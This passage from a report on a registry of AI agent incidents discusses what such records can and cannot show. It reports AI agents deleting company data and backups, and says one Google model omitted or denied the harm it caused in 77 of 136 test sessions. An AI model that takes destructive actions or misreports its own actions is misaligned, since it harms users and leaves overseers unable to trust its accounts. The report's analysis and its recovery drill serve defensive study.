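| Real attacks or attempts | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Almost all the records with an approval step come from researchers who found or demonstrated a weakness, and such work rarely harms anyone. Only two other records include an approval step, so the registry can't show whether approval prevents harm. Kumar and colleagues make the same point and warn against using their counts to judge safeguards. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

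The registry also can't show how often agents fail, because tasks completed without incident don't make the news. If ten companies reported that unsupervised agents had deleted their data, the failure rate would be 1 in 1,000 if agents had completed 10,000 similar tasks in that time, but 1 in a million if they had completed 10 million. The registry misses successful safeguards too, since a company has little reason to announce that its agent tried to delete a database and couldn't.

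Reported recoveries may also be unrepresentative. Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views, and a customer with less publicity might have waited longer for help. But a developer who restores a deleted folder in two minutes probably won't report it.

Individual reports can be wrong about the cause as well. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 reports they collected. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Reports also often leave out what happened just before the damage. Wang and colleagues think this missing context may be why they couldn't reproduce their cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions.

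An agent's own explanation isn't a reliable account of what happened. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent what had happened, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model wrote this afterwards in answer to an accusing question, though many readers treated it as a confession. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one Google model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

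The online shop can use a drill to learn more about its own risk. It could copy all its systems, including the backups, and give someone the same credentials as the agent. That person would try to delete every order and its backups, and a colleague would then try to restore the data without the hosting company's help. If the colleague can't, the shop should treat deletion as irreversible when it decides what the agent may do.
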